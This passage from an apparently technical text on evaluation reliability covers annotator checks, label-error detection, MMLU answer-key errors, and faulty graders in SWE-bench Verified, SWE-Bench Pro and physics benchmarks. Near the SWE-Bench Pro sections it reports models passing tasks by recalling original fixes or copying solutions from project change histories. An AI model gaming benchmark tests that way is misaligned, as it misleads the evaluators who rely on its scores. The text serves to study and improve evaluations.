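Blind repeats are items that the same annotator receives a second time without notice, preferably weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer on 15% of repeats is making random slips on about 8% of items, if the slips are independent (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15). Repeats also help explain disagreement between annotators. If each annotator is consistent but they differ from each other, they probably read the rule differently. Annotators who contradict themselves are careless, or the photographs are too unclear to judge.

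Undeclared use of language models can undermine all these checks. Annotators who paste their items into the same chatbot may pass the controls, repeat their answers and agree with each other. The company then mistakes a model's labels for human ones, and those labels may favour a tested model that tends to give similar answers. Ticked boxes have no writing style to examine, so the auditor has to look for other signs, such as answer times that don't vary with difficulty or mistakes that models also make. Models often share mistakes. In Kohli's experiment, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. An auditor can use items that models get wrong and most people get right as extra controls. A few matching mistakes are reason to talk to the annotator but not proof of model use, since people get some of these items wrong too.

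### When a model may replace an annotator

Instead of banning language models, the company could use one openly as an annotator, provided that it does the job as well as a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to test this without knowing the right answers. It requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items:

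1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Test statistically whether the model does about as well as the annotator or better, with a small allowance because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This procedure needs the same people to label all the items. Many projects divide the items among a large pool of annotators, and 11 of the 20 datasets Omar and colleagues collected do not meet the requirement. Their AltRA-Test needs only three human labels per item, from any annotators. It draws a random sample of such items, replaces one of the three labels with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may lower alpha by up to 10% of the gap between the human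 alpha and 1, so a human alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. Omar and colleagues repeated the draw 300 times and passed a model if alpha stayed within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

The study tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). The figure rises to 95 (47%) if each model is scored on the best of up to five prompting methods, but that is somewhat generous because several attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck.

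Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. High agreement among human annotators doesn't show that a model can do their work. They agreed very well on the loneliness data, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

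One of the image datasets has independently established labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. The average human annotator labelled 94% of its items correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test, although it comes from a single dataset on which people rarely disagree.

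When annotators barely agree, a pass means little, because the model's labels can hardly lower their agreement further. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when that alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, such as accepting crushed corners.

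Passing the test supports replacing one human label in three, but the test did not measure the effect of replacing all three with labels from different models. At the error correlation Kohli found (0.391), three models are equivalent to only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) ≈ 1.7 independent votes.

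## Finding and counting wrong labels

Suppose the parcel company's annotators have finished, and 40 of the 1,000 labels in the evaluation set are wrong. An evaluator may want to know how many labels are wrong, in order to judge how far to trust the test score, or which ones, in order to correct them. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. If a program flags 40 photographs and only 20 of them have a wrong label, its count is exactly right, but it has found half of the errors and sent reviewers to 20 labels that were fine. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give the general relation:

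estimated error rate = true error rate × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the program flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Both are 50% here, so the number of flags equals the number of wrong labels.

### Checking a random sample

To estimate the error rate, an auditor draws a random sample of labels and asks someone to label those cases again without seeing the original answers. A reviewer who sees the original label tends to look for reasons to agree with it. Where the two labels differ, a specialist chooses between them without knowing which is the original, since the new label may be wrong. The specialist also needs to be able to answer "unclear". The Stanford AI Lab separates ambiguous benchmark questions from questions with a wrong answer key, which need different repairs.

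An auditor who checks 300 labels and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all labels are wrong. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and for higher error rates it is lower. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of labels checked. If the auditor instead finds 12 errors in the 300, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.9%.

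A simple random sample gives an imprecise error rate for rare labels. Only about 24 of the 300 photographs would be labelled "damaged", and finding no errors in 24 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 12%. The auditor can instead check all 80 "damaged" labels and 220 of the "intact" ones, calculate an error rate for each group, and weight the two rates by the labels' shares of the dataset, 8% and 92%.

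Error rates do vary this much between groups. Larson and Leach found 1.5% wrong labels among résumés and 31.3% among letters in RVL-CDIP, the collection of tobacco-company documents. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates from a stratified sample that 6.49% of questions contain errors in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge for language models. In virology, the figure was 57%. These errors include unclear questions and questions with several right answers. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer key.

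The result also depends on who does the relabelling. Two groups have relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, producing the label sets ReImageNet and ReaL. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets of labels agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images.

Reviewers also miss errors. Guo had one annotator blindly relabel a sample from part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. The annotator's labels implied an error rate of 41%, or 57% after correcting for errors the annotator tended to miss. Models can miss even more. On ImageNet-A, another difficult set, the annotator's labels implied an error rate of 10% (interval 5% to 16%), while two vision-language models found only 4.0%.

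### Confident learning

A random check of 300 parcels would turn up about 12 of the 40 wrong labels. To find the other 28, someone would have to check the remaining 700 photographs or know where to look. Confident learning, a method that Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, uses a model's predictions to narrow the search:

1. Split the labelled photographs into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth. Repeat this until every photograph has a probability for each class from a model that did not train on it. These are out-of-sample probabilities.
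2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the models give to "damaged" among photographs with that label, and likewise for "intact".
3. For each photograph, find the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable one. If that class differs from the recorded label, count a likely swap.
4. Scale the counts to the number of labels in each class, which gives an estimate of the error rate.
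5. Rank the suspects, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability, and send the list to reviewers.

Suppose the threshold is 0.55 for "damaged" and 0.95 for "intact". A photograph labelled "intact" with a damage probability of 0.60 goes on the list. One labelled "damaged" with a damage probability of 0.20 does not, because its probability of being intact, 0.80, is below 0.95. The thresholds differ because the models' predictions are less confident for damaged parcels. A threshold of 0.9 for both classes would miss most of the damaged parcels that an inspector had labelled "intact".

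| Recorded label | Predictions point to "intact" | Predictions point to "damaged" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 850 | 18 |
| Damaged | 6 | 50 |

The remaining 76 photographs reach neither threshold. Scaling 18 out of 868 to the 920 "intact" labels gives about 19 errors, and scaling 6 out of 56 to the 80 "damaged" labels gives about 9. The estimated error rate is therefore 2.8%, and reviewers receive a list of 24 photographs to check instead of all 1,000. Since 40 labels are actually wrong, the estimate is too low and the list is incomplete.

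The first step prevents a model from being used to check labels that it has memorised. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with known label errors. In one case, where 39.4% of the labels were wrong, the model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the training data. After 40 passes they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the model had learned to reproduce the errors.

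The team then ran confident learning with four extra models, each trained on three quarters of the data. Averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels, 85% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the estimated error rate was 93% of the true rate. By the relation above, the method found roughly 79% of the wrong labels. It also flagged 4.6% of the labels in a 100-class dataset that the team treated as clean, so when the estimated error rate is low, most of the flags may be false alarms.

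Li and colleagues propose a check for someone who takes over a finished model together with its training data. It takes 14 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes for training four more models. The check calculates how each example would change the model's weights if training continued, and flags the example if the pattern of changes fits another class better than the recorded one. This works even after the model has memorised the label. About 94% of the flags were right, but the estimated rate of wrong labels was only 74% of the true rate, so the team treats the estimate as a lower bound.

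The check mostly missed errors between similar classes. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that the team had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. Human annotators' mistakes are mostly between related species.

### Mistakes that the model has learned

Larson and Leach compared confident learning with a full human review of RVL-CDIP. The method estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong, whereas the reviewers judged 11.8% to be wrong or impossible to settle. Confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the method can only suggest one of the dataset's 16 document types and some pages belong to none of them. But even with a generous allowance for such pages, it would have missed most of the wrong labels.

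Consistent mistakes are a likely reason. If the parcel inspectors occasionally press the wrong key, a model trained on the other labels will still learn what damage looks like and will disagree with the wrong ones. If they always label crushed corners as intact, a model trained on any three of the four parts of the data learns the same mistake and agrees with every such label in the fourth. Out-of-sample predictions prevent a model from memorising individual labels, but not from learning a wrong rule. LayoutLMv3 probably learned such rules from RVL-CDIP, since it repeated most of the wrong labels that the audit later corrected.

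More data with the same labels would only reinforce the rule the model has learned. The company needs labels from an outside source, such as people with no ties to the original inspectors who label a random sample using a written definition of damage. RVL-CDIP had no published definitions of its categories until Larson and Leach wrote some, so earlier users had no agreed way to decide whether a page was a letter.

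### Effects on scores and rankings

Suppose a model is right on a share a of cases, and a share e of two-way labels is flipped independently of its mistakes. Then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

For a model that is 95% accurate and labels that are 5% wrong, this gives:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

When there are only two possible answers, the model loses credit if it is right and the label is wrong, and gains a little if both are wrong, because they then match. Independent label errors shrink the differences between models but keep their order. If 5% of labels are wrong, a gap of 2 points between two models becomes 1.8 points. An evaluator who knows the error rate can reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy of 95%.

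Dependent errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model is only 93% accurate, but it learned from the same inspectors and repeats four fifths of their mistakes. The model and the label are both wrong on 4% of the parcels, and those answers are counted as correct. The 3% where only the model is wrong and the 1% where only the label is wrong are counted as errors. The second model's measured accuracy is therefore 96%, which is 5.5 points higher than the better model's.

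Even independent errors can badly distort measures that concern a rare class. The parcel model has a true accuracy of 88% and a true sensitivity of 75%. If 2% of the labels are flipped at random, about 18 intact parcels are labelled "damaged", alongside 78 that really are damaged. The model correctly leaves most of those 18 unflagged, but each one it leaves unflagged counts as missed damage. Measured accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, to 86.5%, while measured sensitivity falls to 63%.

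If 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's test labels are wrong, the same share as in the whole collection, a model that never repeated a wrong label could score at most 89.5%. The model with the best published score, 98.8%, would have to match about nine in ten of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach therefore doubt that the small differences between the leading models reflect how well they classify documents.

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets and showed that label errors can change which model ranks higher. More recent audits have found smaller effects. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers, no top-ten model moved more than two places. The best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.2. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests twelve language models on medical questions. Removing 125 questions with doubtful answer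 keys raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and left the order unchanged, apart from breaking one tie. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing the best of the twelve, but it could determine whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

### Hard test sets and audits of failures

As models approach perfect scores, benchmark builders often make a harder test by keeping only the examples that current models get wrong. In an image benchmark, this keeps unusual photographs that models misclassify, but it also keeps ordinary photographs with wrong labels, because a model's correct answer is marked as an error.

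Guo measured the result on ImageNet's validation images. Of the 50,000 images, 1,892 were misclassified by all 66 classifiers selected for the main analysis. The ReImageNet annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of the 1,833 had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. With the ReaL labels, the figures are 69% and 15.7%, so the pattern does not depend on one set of relabellers. Such a filter is meant to find correctly labelled images of a single object that models still misclassify, but only 11% of the 1,833 were of this kind. Most of the other correctly labelled images showed several objects.

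The concentration follows from a simple relation:

share wrong among kept images = share wrong overall × share of wrong labels kept / share of all images kept

According to Guo's figures, all 66 classifiers "failed" on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but on less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. As the filter became stricter, the share of wrong labels among the kept images grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of kept images halved.

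These figures describe a filter, and not every benchmark built with one has the same problem. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A has an estimated error rate of 10%, which is no worse than ImageNet's. ImageNet-A's builders also filtered images with a classifier, but human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors. The parcel company could likewise build a hard test from its model's failures if people relabelled every photograph blind before adding it. Guo also asks builders to run their filter on images that someone has already relabelled and to publish the error rate among those it keeps.

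Auditors can find many wrong labels by reviewing images that classifiers get wrong, but these images are a poor basis for estimating the total. An auditor who reviewed only the 1,892 images would find wrong labels in most of them but miss about four fifths of all the wrong labels in ImageNet. An auditor who reviewed everything a single classifier gets wrong would have to check a quarter of all the images and would still miss more than a third of the wrong labels.

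Some evaluators check only the labels that models disagree with. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning in language models, checked the answer keys of multiple-choice questions where at most one model had matched the key, and corrected two. This check would have missed a wrong key that two or more models matched. Such audits also raise scores, as in the eye-imaging studies where a specialist reviewed only the disputed cases.

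*From Small to Large* has a better design, because it mixes in questions that the models got right. Its auditor examined 612 questions in random order: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models had missed, and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. The final list of doubtful questions includes 60 of the 445 disputed questions, at least 59 of the 107 missed ones, and at most 6 of the 60 solved ones. Only 4 of the 60 doubtful questions in the first group had a wrong key, while 39 were ambiguous or flawed and 15 had a second, equally defensible answer.

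The auditor was also a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It could see the answer key but not the other models' answers, so it was not fully blind. In 45 of the cases where most models had agreed on an answer other than the key, the auditor chose the same answer as they did. Language models share many mistakes, so some of these keys may be right, and a clinician still needs to review the flagged questions.

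Even complete agreement is weak evidence in some settings. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. The keys may also contain errors, but a reviewer has to check each question to find out. Showing the model evidence against its answer helped to separate wrong answers from right ones, as it abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

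### The MMLU answer keys

In a preprint that appeared on December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between much more varied models to search for errors in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

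The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The answer shared by all 12 models was correct in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an answer that matched neither the key nor the models. One of the 61 questions was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

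An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had identified 34 of the 63 errors, and Yue and Vance added 29. In every case they could resolve where the models all gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the key was wrong. That makes the method an excellent way to find wrong keys, but neither 91% (63 of 69) nor 1.2% (63 of 5,406) is an error rate for MMLU. The first covers only questions flagged by this method. The second leaves out every wrong key where at least one model chose the keyed answer or the models' answers differed from each other.

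MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously answered against only 34 of them. The other 51 bring the number of known wrong keys to 114, or 2.1%. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, as it did of those 85, the total would be about 158, or 2.9%. This rough estimate is probably low, since experts and models both tend to find the most obvious errors. It also can't be compared directly with the 6.49% from *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which also counts unclear questions. A firmer figure would require reviewers to answer a random sample of the other 5,337 questions without seeing the key.

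## Whether automatic marking accepts right answers

Marking a multiple-choice question only requires comparing two letters. A request to repair a program or derive a formula has many right answers, and nobody can list them all in advance. The work of the label then falls to a grader, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a share c of tasks correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share w of the wrong ones. Then:

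measured pass rate = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × w

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right (c), and the grader rejects 20% of right answers (r) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (w). The measured pass rate is also 60%, even though the grader mismarks 24 of every 100 answers. With the same grader, a better model with c = 95% would score only 77.5%. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers for the grader to accept, so their scores depend more on how often it rejects right ones.

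A right answer can also fail because the task is faulty. Suppose the parcel company asks a language model to write damage reports. If it asks for "the length of the tear" and the box has two tears, no grader can mark the answer fairly, so the company has to rewrite the request and run the model again. If the reference answer is "2.4 kg" and the grader rejects "2,400 g", the fault is in the grader instead, and the company can replace it and re-mark the old answers.

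### How a repaired bug becomes a task

The most closely audited graders belong to SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit a whole software project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a bug that someone has already repaired becomes a task:

1. A user of an open-source project reports a bug. A contributor writes a repair, called a patch, together with tests, and the project's maintainers merge both into the code.
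2. The benchmark's builders take the code as it stood before the repair and use the bug report as the request.
3. They run the project's tests on the old and the repaired code. Tests that fail before the repair and pass after it check whether the bug is gone. Tests that pass both times check that nothing else has broken.
4. The agent receives the old code and the report, but not the tests, and writes its own patch. It solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

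The contributor wrote the tests to confirm one particular repair, not to accept every repair that works. In one task, the report described a function that ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the contributors had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one developer thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and for 38.3%, at least one found the request too vague. OpenAI removed any task that drew a serious objection from even one developer. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks reviewed, probably including some sound ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

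### The failures on SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the scores, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imported a function named "get_annotation", which the request never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a different function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the request did not describe. In one such task, the original contributor had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only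 one.

Faulty tasks, like wrong labels, are concentrated among failures, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks. It represents 82 of 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 are all sound. Even that minimum is well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

Faulty tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the request did not mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

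Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's request and tests, and asked whether the tests would accept every correct repair that a competent developer might write from the request alone. They flagged a task if both models answered no. On 206 tasks known to be either overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Nearly all leading agents solve those sound tasks, so the false alarm rate may be higher on difficult tasks.

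The two judges flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified. On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the failed patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and then re-marked 2,186 patches. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the submissions' scores by up to 12 points. Some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the same model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

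Automatic marking also often accepts wrong answers. Aggarwal and Hu cite work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading submissions. Correcting only one of the two kinds of error could make a score less accurate, as with the labels and duplicates in RVL-CDIP.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer than those in SWE-Bench Verified and come with more detailed requests. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the requests, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and investigated the code before a researcher made the final judgement. In the other,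 five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before consulting the filter's analysis. OpenAI reports that the agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

The audit sorts the faults into four types. The examples below are invented and concern the request "Printing a label crashes when the parcel's weight is blank. Please fix this."

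| Fault | Example | Grader's error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Only a label reading "Weight n/a" passes, though the request leaves the wording open | Rejects right answers |
| Underspecified request | The program must also write to an error log that the request doesn't mention | Rejects right answers |
| Low-coverage test | Any patch that stops the crash passes, even if the label comes out empty | Accepts wrong answers |
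| Misleading request | The request adds "print 0 kg", but the test requires "unknown" | Rejects right answers |

An answer can fail over a small detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose text asked for one space while the hidden test required two. The types of fault overlap because a missing detail can count as a fault in either the test or the request. The two reviews agreed on the type in 74% of cases.

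Both percentages count the 445 tasks that passed the filter as sound, although nobody reviewed them closely. If one in ten of those were broken, the engineers' 34% would become 40%. Low-coverage tests are the fault the filter is most likely to have missed, because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The two reviews also differed most on this fault, which engineers chose as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

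An independent audit in February 2026 avoided this problem by drawing 100 tasks at random. It relied heavily on a language model's analysis, and most often found tests that barely checked the requested function. One task used a test copied from before the project corrected a mistake. The test required the operator "is not one of" to return "false" for a number that was missing from the list, so a correct program would fail.

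If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10 percentage points of its score must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original repair could explain those passes. The Decoder reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Further gains on the benchmark could therefore come from something other than better programming, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

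Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other developers can't recompute their scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the review's results, the hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Repairing the benchmark

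In October 2026 the benchmark's makers published a revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the request passes and every other solution fails. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. OpenAI's filter had flagged only 286 tasks, so at least 194 of these 480 had escaped close review in July. But 223 of the 480 needed changes only to their grading files, such as running fewer unrelated tests, so not all were broken in OpenAI's sense.

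When a hidden test checked behaviour that the request left out, engineers added that behaviour to the request rather than editing the test to match. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the original contributor happened to write the code. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor its solution, then wrote a solution using only the revised request. The revision went ahead only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

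Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so few are still too hard for the best models. Many of the repairs add to the request an exact value, message or order that the tests already required. This makes the marking fairer but the requests less like ordinary bug reports, whose writers seldom know such details. A company whose staff write short, vague requests would still need to test a model on such requests.

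Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. *TestJack* (2026) classifies the requests in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. In the two of these tasks that it examines in detail, every attempt it audited passed the official tests, so a vague request does not always lead to a wrong mark.

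### Re-marking physics answers

Physics questions make it easier to separate a faulty grader from a faulty task, because each is meant to have a single final answer. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The reviewers assigned each case to one of three categories:

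- **Benchmark error:** the question or its reference answer is defective.
- **Grader error:** the question and the reference are sound and the model is right, but the grader rejects the answer.
- **Model error:** the question and the reference are sound and the model is wrong.

On four of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol attempted 502 questions and the graders rejected its answers to 250. The physicists attributed 143 of the rejections to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6·P/18, which is the same number. Another reference answer gave a ratio as −√2, although that ratio can't be negative.

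The team then dropped the defective questions and retested the models with a language model as grader. The last column below shows the highest score GPT-5.6-Sol could have reached if the team had dropped questions but kept the original marks.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Highest score from dropping questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30% |
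| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 18% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions explains little of the increase, so most of it must come from better marking. Both benchmarks had used rule-based marking programs that often failed to recognize equivalent formulas. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers found only 4 grader errors but 86 defective questions, and removing those questions is enough to account for the whole increase.

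For the other two benchmarks, experts repaired questions where they could. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, and from 32.3% on all 70 CritPt challenges to 87.5% on the 54 that remained after review. CritPt's reference answers are private, so the experts worked out their own. On the 56 challenges they reviewed, the model scored 82.6% against these new answers even before they repaired any questions, so the marking probably explains most of the rise on CritPt.

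The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On the first four benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, so the audit could find wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system, which could have influenced them. Two physicists reviewed 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56, or 29%. In most of these disagreements, both found that the model was not at fault and differed only over whether the error lay in the benchmark or the grader. In 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled every disagreement.

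### Testing a grader before relying on it

A simple check is to give the grader one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the original repair passes each of their 642 tasks and that an empty patch fails. Testing a wrong answer would have exposed a fault that Farrag (2026) reports in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*. The released checking code for a set of short Python exercises defined its tests but never ran them, so wrong programs could pass as easily as right ones.

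Farrag repeated an earlier experiment that used language models to grade short programs. With the original scoring, six models appeared to reject 20.3% of the correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any fault. After Farrag audited the programs and corrected disputed labels, the figure fell to 5.9%, and the models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs. Testing a grader therefore also requires checking the test's labels.

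An overly strict test passes the simple check because the original repair always satisfies it. Finding this fault requires correct answers that differ from the reference. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 new coding tasks, nearly half of which come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive patches that the grader must classify correctly. These patches test the grader in the same way that hidden control items test human annotators.

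The parcel company could collect 50 right and 50 wrong damage reports from several writers and models, and measure r and w separately. It could then reverse the formula for the pass rate:

c = (measured pass rate − w) / (1 − r − w)

If the grader rejects 20% of right answers (r) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (w), a measured accuracy of 77.5% again corrects to 95%. The correction works only if the control reports resemble the tested model's answers, because a grader that handles plain sentences well may fail on tables. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because with only 50 right and 50 wrong control reports, r and w each have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points.

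### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In real use, a patch has to satisfy the maintainers responsible for the software as well as the tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and, as a control, 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. The study therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

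Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 points below their test scores. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check.

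The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The result shows how far a test score can overstate readiness for use, but it doesn't show what an agent could achieve with feedback.

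The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. By contrast, 61% of failed patches passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests. The results may differ because Aggarwal and Hu's patches came only from tasks with suspect tests, and because a maintainer can turn down a working patch for its style. With only 27 tasks in the maintainers' sample, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could also be as high as 19%.

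Maintainers may be stricter when they know that a model wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. Respondents also rely less on test coverage when they approve AI-written code.

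Merged code can still be faulty. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would need one.

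## What makes a test set representative

Even if every feature, label and mark is right, a test score can still mislead if the test set contains the wrong cases. Developers often promise a "representative" test set, but the word has several meanings. In four articles published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected its uses in everyday, scientific and statistical writing. Some writers used it as little more than praise for their data, but others gave it more definite meanings, three of which matter for testing a model.

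A representative test set can be a miniature of the target population, with every kind of case in its true proportion. It can cover the population, with at least some cases of every kind. Or it can let evaluators estimate the figure they want without systematic error.

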